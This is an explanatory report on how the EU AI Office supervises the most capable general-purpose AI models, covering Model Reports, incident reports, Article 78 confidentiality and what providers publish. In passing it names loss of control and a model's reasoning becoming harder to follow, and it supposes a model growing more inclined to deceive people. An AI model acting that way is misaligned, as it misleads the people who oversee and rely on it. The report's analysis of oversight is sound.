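# What the EU AI Office publishes from its supervision of the most capable AI models

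## What the AI Office is and what it receives

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are the finished products that people use. National authorities enforce a large share of those rules. Chapter V concerns the models underlying these systems, each of which can power many different products. The European Commission alone enforces this chapter, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and it does so through a department called the AI Office.

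Companies with the most capable models must notify the Commission of each one, assess the large-scale harm it could do, and report serious incidents. One public body therefore collects risk information from several competing companies. The rules on public access to this information differ by document.

### A department of the Commission

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act took effect, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The law firm Steptoe places it within the directorate-general for digital policy, and Article 3(47) of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore makes the formal decisions and imposes the fines, even where AI Office staff do all the work behind them.

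The office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One is the AI Safety unit, and the others work on areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy, so well under 125 people read companies' risk assessments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small. It also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can send it formal alerts about a model.

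### Which models fall under supervision

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Large language models are the usual example. Nobody can list all the tasks in advance, so the Commission uses training compute as a rough test. It expects a model to qualify if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

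This group includes a much smaller class, the general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models. Such a risk significantly affects the EU market, because of a model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

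The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter the class. The first is to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The second is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold may change, since the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

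A provider is the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The summary of training content is the only item that the two articles require a company to publish.

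The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, companies had to send the AI Office notifications and incident reports, but it could not penalise those that sent nothing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes that year as one in which the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the AI Office may not yet have a full file on those models.

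### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires a company to assess systemic risks, but it sets no format or timetable for the assessment and does not require the company to send it to anyone. It requires companies to send information unprompted only about serious incidents. The detailed reports that the AI Office receives come from a second instrument, the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code").

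Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the systemic-risk class. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Supervision is simpler for companies that sign, because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

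In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) had reported about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission does not explain the difference beside its list, though companies may withdraw their signatures at any time. The list also does not show which chapters each of the 21 companies signed. This leaves some doubt about whether the smaller companies signed the safety chapter, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it optional for providers that have no systemic-risk model and plan none.

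As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the four was on the Commission's list in September. Non-signatories have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less of what they do. The deadlines and content requirements described below for Frameworks and Model Reports apply only to signatories.

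### What arrives before a model is released

The first document is a notification, which a provider must send within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan their compute before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance, and a notification can be due before training has finished. The notification gives the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it.

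With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that even a model with good safeguards carries risks that need continued assessment. The Commission uses these notifications to compile the list of systemic-risk models that it must publish under Article 52(6), subject to trade secrets.

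The second document is the Safety and Security Framework, a company's general rules for assessing and reducing systemic risk across all its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a signatory to approve the Framework internally within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office then gets unredacted access to the Framework within five business days.

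Much of a Framework describes procedure, such as who in the company is responsible for which risk and when in development it runs extra tests. The risk tiers and forecasts are more revealing. A signatory defines levels of dangerous capability, describes the safeguards each level would require, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest level its models have reached so far. Signatories must also review the Framework at least every 12 months and record any departures from it. Measure 1.4 of the Code, which governs what goes to the AI Office, covers the Framework and its updates but does not mention this review, so the office may have to ask for it.

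The third and largest document is the Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"), which covers one model, or several if their risk assessments depend on each other. The AI Office must have access to it by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for releasing the model and any changes to the wider risk landscape.

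### What a Model Report contains

The report first describes the model's architecture, training, capabilities and expected uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It also includes the company's specification of how the model should behave, including the topics it should refuse and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message).

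A signatory must also justify releasing the model by explaining in detail why it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and with what safety margin. It must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company has to update the report, which gives the AI Office something to check later. The company also describes how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

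Under Measure 7.3, the company supports its argument with all results of evaluations relevant to systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities and any comparisons with human performance. It must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are too few to establish how often a rare behaviour occurs, but they let a reader see whether the test measured what the company claims, which a score alone does not show.

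The report also covers safeguards and their limitations, security measures, and available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, who decide whether their findings become public. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain why the Code allowed this.

Two further parts concern future developments. In one, the company describes in general terms the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ. In the other, Measure 7.5, it reports anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Competitors would most like to have the kind of information in both parts, and it is hard to imagine companies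 publishing it voluntarily in any detail.

### What arrives afterwards

A signatory must update its Model Report whenever something materially undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident, a jump in capability or a better test that casts doubt on earlier results. If the signatory changes the model, it must complete the update before the changed version goes on the market. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. It gives the AI Office each update within five business days of approving it internally, with a log of what changed and why.

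Companies send the AI Office separate reports on serious incidents in which a model played a part, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reports describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and eventually include an analysis of the root cause.

The AI Office receives other material only on request. Providers must keep technical documentation available to it, and signatories keep fuller descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make formal requests for information under Article 91.

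The last group of inputs comes from people other than the providers. The European Commission announced three channels in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and promised to treat submissions confidentially. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains how the channels differ. Companies that build on someone else's model can file a reasoned complaint against its provider under Article 89(2), but must identify themselves. Staff and contractors can report anonymously through the Whistleblower Tool. The general Complaint Tool, the only one open to any member of the public, covers AI systems but excludes the model duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a citizen who suspects that a company did a poor risk assessment of its model cannot use it to complain.

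| What the AI Office receives | Legal basis | Deadline | Does any rule require publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model | Article 52(1) | Two weeks | No, but the Commission must publish a list of the models (Article 52(6)) |
| Framework and updates | Code, Measure 1.4 | Five business days after internal approval | A summary, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (Measure 10.2) |
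| Model Report | Code, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and 7.7 | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
| Model Report updates | Code, Measures 7.6 and 7.7 | Five business days after internal approval; at least every six months for the most capable models | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious-incident reports | Article 55(1)(c); Code, Measure 9.3 | First report in two to 15 days | No |
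| Technical documentation | Article 53(1)(a); Code, Measure 10.1 | On request | No |
| Answers to requests for information | Article 91 | Set in each request | No |
| Non-signatories' evidence of compliance | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | None fixed | No |
| Complaints from companies that build on a model | Article 89(2) | None | No |
| Whistleblower reports | Article 87 | None | No |

The Code does not stop a company from publishing more than the last column shows, and Measure 7.7 lists a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver a Model Report. The AI Office has less freedom to publish what it holds, because the final clauses of Articles 53 and 55 place everything obtained under them, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78.

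## What the confidentiality rules protect and what they allow

Article 78, the AI Act's general confidentiality clause, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, such as members of the Scientific Panel or outside experts who test a model for the AI Office. Companies may still publish their own reports, so the legal dispute is about what the AI Office may publish without their agreement.

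The clause's first paragraph is almost identical to one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the Act's text. Legislators used standard wording from product regulation, and it gives little guidance on what a regulator should tell the public about the most capable AI models.

### How Article 78 reaches what providers send

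Two clauses link providers' submissions to Article 78. Article 53(7) covers "any information or documentation obtained pursuant to this Article, including trade secrets", according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Article 55(3), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, uses the same words. Because of the word "including", both clauses also cover documents that contain no trade secrets. Neither clause makes those documents confidential by itself; the degree of protection depends on what Article 78 requires.

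Article 78 directly covers information that the AI Office receives under other articles, such as notifications under Article 52 and answers to requests under Article 91, because it applies to everything that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks. Signatories to the Code acknowledge in recital (d) of its safety chapter that Article 78 governs what they send to the AI Office. This removes a small doubt about whether Article 78 covers Model Reports, which the Code requires but Article 55 does not mention.

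The confidentiality protection in Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, the day the providers' duties began. The EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists Article 78 by name among the provisions that started early. Websites that reproduce the Act disagree about the date, and one widely used copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 78* wrongly gives 2 August 2026, when the rest of the chapter started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended much of the Act in July 2026, left Articles 53, 55 and 78 unchanged.

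Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which predates the AI Act, also forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. This includes in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty binds AI Office staff whatever the AI Act provides, because they are Commission staff. In *Bank Austria* (2006), the EU's lower court held that information is covered only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at risk objectively deserves protection. A company's wish for secrecy is therefore not enough. The court also held that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of its offence.

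### The interests that Article 78 lists

Article 78(1) requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information "in such a manner as to protect, in particular" five interests:

- **Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code.** Most objections from providers would rest on this one.
- **The effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits.** The AI Office could rely on it to keep quiet about which tests it plans to run on a model.
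- **Public and national security.** Test results that explain how a model helped someone work on a pathogen would fall here.
- **The conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings.** This covers an open case against a provider.
- **Information classified under EU or national law.** A Model Report would rarely contain any, though an intelligence agency's assessment of a model might.

Only the protection of business information and intellectual property is meant to benefit the provider, who can waive it by agreeing to publication. Even then, the AI Office could still have to withhold a document on security grounds.

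The AI Office could stretch "effective implementation" to keep nearly everything it holds confidential, arguing that companies write less candidly when they expect publication. That worry is reasonable, since much of the detail in a Model Report depends on the company's own judgement, but the Act gives it less support than one might expect. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, and does not mention companies. Effective implementation can also be a reason to publish, because outside researchers cannot find the mistakes in a risk assessment they have never read.

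### Limits on collecting and keeping data

Article 78(2) limits what authorities may request to data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci instead treats "strictly necessary" as a threshold that regulators must meet before they disclose anything. The official text affects publication only indirectly, because the AI Office could not demand a standard set of test scores from every provider just to publish a league table. It would have to need the scores for supervision.

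Authorities must also protect the data against cyberattack and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Article 78 sets no fixed period, so how long the AI Office can keep data depends largely on how broadly it defines that purpose. If the purpose is to judge whether one model was safe to release, the office may no longer need the Model Report once the company withdraws the model. If the purpose is to supervise the provider, the office needs old reports for as long as the company keeps releasing models. For example, it can only judge a forecast made in 2026 by comparing it with the models of 2028.

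The broader definition fits the Code better, since signatories must keep updating their assessments and forecasts. Possible penalties are another reason to keep files. For AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, the EU's amending regulation gives the Office five years from an infringement to act. Article 78 also requires deletion to comply with other applicable law, and the EU's rules on historical archives may oblige the Commission to preserve some records.

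If the AI Office deleted a company's documents, copies would usually survive, because signatories must keep their own documentation for at least ten years after release. But the company would hold those copies, and the public has no general right to request documents from companies. A historian in 2033 who wanted to know whether a 2026 report had foreseen a later accident would then need the company to share it voluntarily. The duty to delete covers "the data collected", which suggests that the AI Office may keep what its own staff wrote, such as an assessment or a tally of incidents. The Office's remaining record would therefore depend largely on whether staff write down their conclusions before they delete the evidence. The Office also has a good reason to delete the documents, because spies would be interested in detailed safety reports on the most capable models and could not steal deleted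 files from it.

### Warnings and exchanges with other authorities

Article 78(3) covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission. Anyone who wants to disclose it must first consult the authority that supplied it, but does not need its consent. The provision ends with a condition about high-risk AI systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, and it is unclear from the grammar whether the whole duty to consult applies only to those systems. This matters little for models, because providers send most of their material directly to the AI Office.

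Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, for instance, Article 78 would not stop the Commission from issuing a warning it was otherwise entitled to give.

The paragraph preserves existing rights and creates no new ones, so the Commission still needs that entitlement from another source. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the powers of a market surveillance authority over products such as a chatbot built by the model's own developer. EU market surveillance law includes the power to make a company alert the public to a risk. The Act contains no equivalent express power to issue a public warning about a model. The Commission would have to rely on its general role in applying EU law, and a provider might argue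 that this is not a sufficient legal basis for revealing information it had submitted in confidence.

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This could help supervision a good deal, since most of the largest providers are American and a regulator abroad may see an incident first. The provision does not make any more information public. Because it refers to "regulatory authorities", a government laboratory that tests models but does not regulate may not qualify.

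### The test for a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943), information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions, which Margoni and King (2026) set out in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*. The information must not be generally known, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

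National courts also routinely reject vague claims, such as the claim that all of a company's information is secret, according to a survey by the EU's intellectual property office that Margoni and King cite. A provider that stamped "confidential" on every page of a Model Report would be making much the same claim.

Article 78 protects "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, but the Directive does not define the term. Margoni and King follow the legal scholar Mylly in treating it as another name for trade secrets, and they warn that a looser meaning would encourage companies to claim too much as confidential. Their worry is justified, but their interpretation is open to doubt. The Act names both terms, and Article 339 of the Treaty protects information about business relations and costs without referring to the Directive. A court could therefore decide that "confidential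 business information" covers more than trade secrets.

Article 78 also lifts the protection of trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Directive. These are exercising freedom of expression and information, exposing misconduct in the public interest, disclosure by workers to their representatives, and protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. In the Directive these are defences, so if a company sues a journalist or whistleblower over a trade secret and one of them applies, the court must dismiss the claim.

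It is unclear how these defences work for a regulator. Margoni and King read the reference as permitting disclosure when EU law requires it or when it protects a legitimate interest. On that view, the AI Office could publish a trade secret to protect public health. But a defence in a lawsuit does not clearly give the office a power to publish, so it would take a legal risk if it relied on the reference alone. The restrictions on the AI Office come from Article 78 and the Treaty, not from the Directive, which leaves intact any EU rule that requires or allows EU institutions to disclose what companies have submitted (Article 1(2)).

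### Four kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. They easily meet all three conditions if the company guards them, and are no longer secret if the company offers them for download. Weights are the clearest example of a trade secret, but they are seldom a problem in practice because the Code requires companies to send reports about a model, not the model itself.

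A score on a test of dangerous capabilities is harder to classify. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 60% of a set of laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons. If the company has not published the figure, it is not generally known. Its commercial value is doubtful, because a competitor would learn that this level of skill is possible but not how to reach it. Disclosure would harm the company mainly through bad publicity. The company could point to recital 14 of the Directive, which treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. A judge would have to decide whether that includes harm from accurate but unfavourable information. The company would have a stronger case for keeping the test questions secret, along with the techniques that drew out the model's abilities, and security is a separate reason to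 withhold both.

The fact that a company filed an incident report is less like a trade secret. It contains no know-how, and keeping it secret seems to spare the company embarrassment rather than give it an advantage. If "confidential business information" means only trade secrets, it doesn't include this fact. If the term is broader, the company could argue that the fact is protected, though *Bank Austria* suggests that courts will not protect every reputation. The AI Office could still withhold the fact for a time, for example during a police investigation or while publicity might warn an attacker.

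The case for keeping a count of incident reports confidential is the weakest of the four. The AI Office produces the count itself rather than receiving it from a provider, and a sentence such as "we received nine reports this year" reveals nothing about how any company works. The exception is a total so small that readers could work out which company was involved.

### Does Article 78 bar publication altogether?

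A cautious official could read Article 78 as a ban on releasing anything that a provider submits. The main duty in its first paragraph is to respect the confidentiality of information obtained, and the words "in particular" show that the five interests listed there are only examples. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) cover any information, whether secret or not. The Act also expressly provides for the publication of some information, such as the list of models with systemic risk. On this argument, legislators would have done the same for Model Reports if they had wanted the AI Office to release any part of them.

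The other interpretation is that Article 78 protects certain interests and leaves everything else publishable. An authority can only respect the confidentiality of information that is confidential, and the phrase "in such a manner as to protect" ties the duty to a purpose. On this reading, the duty doesn't cover a sentence whose publication would harm none of the listed interests or similar ones. A complete ban on publication would also leave the exception for Article 5 of the Directive with almost no function. The July 2026 amendments support this interpretation too. The European Union's regulation requires the AI Office to publish the main content of its decisions on AI systems under its direct supervision, with regard to confidential information. Legislators evidently thought that officials could separate the secret parts of a file from the rest.

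In *Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice considered which information in the files of Germany's financial regulator was confidential. EU law forbade the regulator to disclose confidential information that it received in its work. The Court held that a company's submissions were confidential only if they were not public and disclosure was likely to harm the company, other people or the proper functioning of supervision. The ruling concerned a different law, but a court would probably apply similar reasoning to Article 78 because the problem is similar.

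The interpretation based on interests is therefore stronger, but it has two limits. It allows but does not require the AI Office to publish, and the third *Baumeister* condition, which concerns the functioning of supervision, still gives officials a defensible reason to refuse. The Court also held that business secrets normally lose their protection after about five years, but the AI Office may have deleted a Model Report by then.

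### Who decides what is secret

A company that submits a report knows best which parts are sensitive, but it also has a motive to exaggerate. The Court of Justice considered this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A person had used the right of access in EU data protection law to ask a credit-scoring company about an automated assessment. The company cited trade secrets as a reason not to disclose the information in full. The Court held that the company could not decide this itself and had to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests case by case. National law could not require that trade secrets always come first.

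Margoni and King argue that the AI Act should work in the same way. A provider would have to show why each item is secret, the AI Office or a national authority would decide and give reasons, and a court could review the decision. They find the same principle in *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about public contracts. There the Court held that an authority may not accept a bidder's claim of secrecy without asking for evidence, and that even when the claim is valid, the authority must disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible. For a Model Report, this would mean publishing a plain summary of a risk finding while withholding the method behind it.

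The comparison is weaker for safety reports. Margoni and King write mainly about the public summary of training data, which the Act requires companies to publish. The person in *Dun & Bradstreet* also had an individual right to the information, and bidders in contract cases have a right to challenge the result. The AI Act gives the public no right to see a Model Report. Anyone who wants one must rely on the general rules on access to documents, which have their own exceptions. The rulings are good authority that a provider's label does not bind the AI Office, but they do not establish that the office must release anything.

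Gauci is more pessimistic, arguing that companies can obstruct a regulator merely by asserting secrecy and that officials may have to litigate before they see the relevant material. This is less convincing for signatories, which have promised the AI Office nearly unredacted reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that withhold what it requests. But he is right that Article 78 contains no procedure for resolving disputes over secrecy. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure setting.

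Margoni and King suggest that the AI Office could adapt a procedure already used in EU competition law. Companies must identify the confidential passages in what they submit, give reasons, and supply a version that others may read. If the AI Office asked for such a version with each Model Report, it would have a publishable text from the start and would need to examine only the disputed deletions. Margoni and King also propose a public register of anonymised decisions on secrecy claims, to discourage companies from claiming too much. Article 78 requires neither measure. Without them, an official who wants to publish a passage must first work out alone whether it is secret. Publishing is also riskier than withholding, because revealing a trade secret could lead to a claim for damages, while withholding an ordinary fact will usually pass unnoticed.

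## What providers publish themselves

A company can publish its own risk assessment without the legal risk an AI Office official would face, because the trade secrets in it belong to the company. Two rules require companies to publish some information. Measure 10.2 of the Code covers summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, and applies only to companies that signed the safety chapter. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act covers training content and applies to every provider of a general-purpose model.

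### The condition in Measure 10.2

Under Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories publish summarised versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and of later updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This wording limits both when a signatory has to publish and how much.

The Code names nobody to decide what is necessary to publish, so each signatory makes the first judgement about its own documents. Publication is probably necessary for a signatory's most capable model. Signatories agree in recital (i) to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and publication serves that objective. Outside researchers can point out a badly designed test, and a company that builds on the model can see which safeguards it has to add itself. A signatory could argue that publication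 is almost never necessary because the AI Office can assess the risk from the full report, but the Office always receives that report, so on this argument Measure 10.2 would never require anything.

Measure 10.2 sets no format, though, and no deadline, so a signatory could publish the summary months after the model's release.

A signatory may remove material that would make its safeguards or security measures less effective, as well as "sensitive commercial information". The Code's glossary does not define this term, so its scope is unclear in much the same way as that of "confidential business information" in Article 78. The company that prepares the summary decides what is sensitive, and readers see only the finished summary.

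After these removals, the summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security mitigations. Under the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a minimum, so a signatory must publish both. The minimum does not cover the company's reasons for releasing the model, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, or the methods behind its test results. Measure 10.2 sets no minimum for Frameworks.

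### Models that need no summary

A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a Framework summary either. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

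The reference model has normally been through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office has its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also be the reference model, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip the summary for a new model by comparing it with an older one that never had a Model Report. This should become less common over time, because a new flagship model will normally beat any model from mid-2025 on the benchmarks. The exemption should mainly benefit smaller and cheaper models.

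The Code applies these tests risk by risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption on biological weapons but not on cyber offence. Measure 10.2 does not address that case, and a cautious signatory would publish unless the model qualified on every risk. The signatory puts its justification in the Model Report, which does not have to be made public. Outsiders who find no summary for a model cannot tell whether the signatory relied on the exemption, judged publication unnecessary or neglected to publish.

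### The summary of training content

The AI Act's own publication duty leaves companies much less choice. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, whatever the model's risk. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it must follow a template that the AI Office released on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model. The second covers data sources, such as public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers processing, including the removal of illegal content.

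Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, and none from a major provider. OpenAI dated the first versions of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 29 and 30 July respectively, only days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty itself, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

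The template still calls for far more than some companies had disclosed voluntarily. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave OpenAI zero for data acquisition, quoting one sentence on data sources from the system card for its o3 model. A system card is a document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and limitations. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* also gave the French signatory Mistral zero, citing its statement "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral cannot lawfully keep to that policy for models it has released since August 2025. However, the template does not cover tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards against misuse, so even a complete summary gives little information about systemic risk.

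### OpenAI's public Framework

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of the Framework it maintains under the Code. Measure 1.1 lists what the full Framework must contain, so a reader can compare the summary with that list.

| What the full Framework must contain | In OpenAI's public summary | Details |
|---|---|---|
| General description of risk assessment and mitigation | Public | Covers cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
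| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons | Partly public | Gives two possible triggers, an updated model and a suspected change in risk, but no schedule |
| Risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk | Partly public | Three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation; safety margins without figures |
| Safeguards required at each tier | Partly public | Describes safeguards in general but ties none to a tier |
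| Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Absent | |
| How outsiders, including governments, influence decisions | Partly public | Says OpenAI may seek expert advice, but not how it affects a release |
| Who is responsible for which risk | Partly public | Gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight and refers readers elsewhere for detail |
| How the company updates the Framework | Public | Includes a promise to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update |

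If OpenAI had published its forecasts, outsiders could check them against later events, but competitors would also learn when it expects its next large advance. The company could therefore probably defend the omission on commercial grounds. Leaving out the safeguards for each tier is harder to justify, since a general statement of what the highest tier requires would hardly help an attacker. But OpenAI says that this document and its Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary policy, together describe its practices, so readers may find some of the missing detail in the framework.

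The summary also describes one of the Code's exemptions more loosely than the Code does. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Affordances include the tools a model can use. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and does not mention propensities or affordances. On that wording, OpenAI might skip an update for a model that had become more inclined to deceive people but no more capable. The difference may just be loose drafting, but outsiders can ask about it because OpenAI published the text.

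The Code is only one reason providers publish documents like this one. OpenAI also wrote its summary to meet California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and Anthropic presents its Frontier Compliance Framework as meeting that law's publication requirement. The Californian law requires publication whether or not it is necessary to assess or mitigate risk. A company that has to publish a framework in California gains little by withholding the same text in Europe.

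### How much of a Model Report becomes public

Companies published test results before the Code existed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing pre-deployment results in model or system cards as common practice. OpenAI says it documents its assessments in a Model Report and publishes "details" of them in system cards or elsewhere, so it can choose which details to publish.

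Anthropic lists its regular publications on its website in enough detail to compare them with the Model Report contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. It publishes a system card with each new model family and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Its list suggests that these parts of a Model Report are public:

- **How the model should behave.** Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, along with updates to their system prompts.

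These are partly public:

- **Description of the model.** System cards cover capabilities, limitations and some information on training.
- **Evaluation results.** System cards include results of safety tests and of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code asks for all relevant results and the methods behind them.
- **Reasons for release.** Risk Reports explain whether Anthropic decided to continue development and deployment. The list does not mention safety margins or the conditions under which the decision would no longer hold.
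- **Safeguards and security.** Risk Reports discuss mitigations, and the Frontier Compliance Framework describes how Anthropic protects model weights.
- **Outside review.** Independent parties review the Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not promise to publish what they write.

Nothing on the list corresponds to these:

- **Random samples of test inputs and outputs.**
- **Development plans for the next six months.**
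- **Changes to the wider risk landscape.**

Individual system cards may contain items that are not on the list, so "absent" here means only that Anthropic does not commit to publishing the item regularly. The gaps are unsurprising, since plans and new techniques are commercially valuable and samples from a test of biological skills could be dangerous to publish. Measure 10.2 does not require publication of any of the three.

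### What studies have measured

Research on company transparency in 2025 and 2026 measured related practices rather than compliance with Measure 10.2. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared the average scores of companies that had signed the Code with those of companies that had not. It concluded that the policy had so far had minimal impact, because penalties had not begun and the Code appeared midway through the study. Any difference between the two groups is therefore due more to which companies signed than to the effects of signing.

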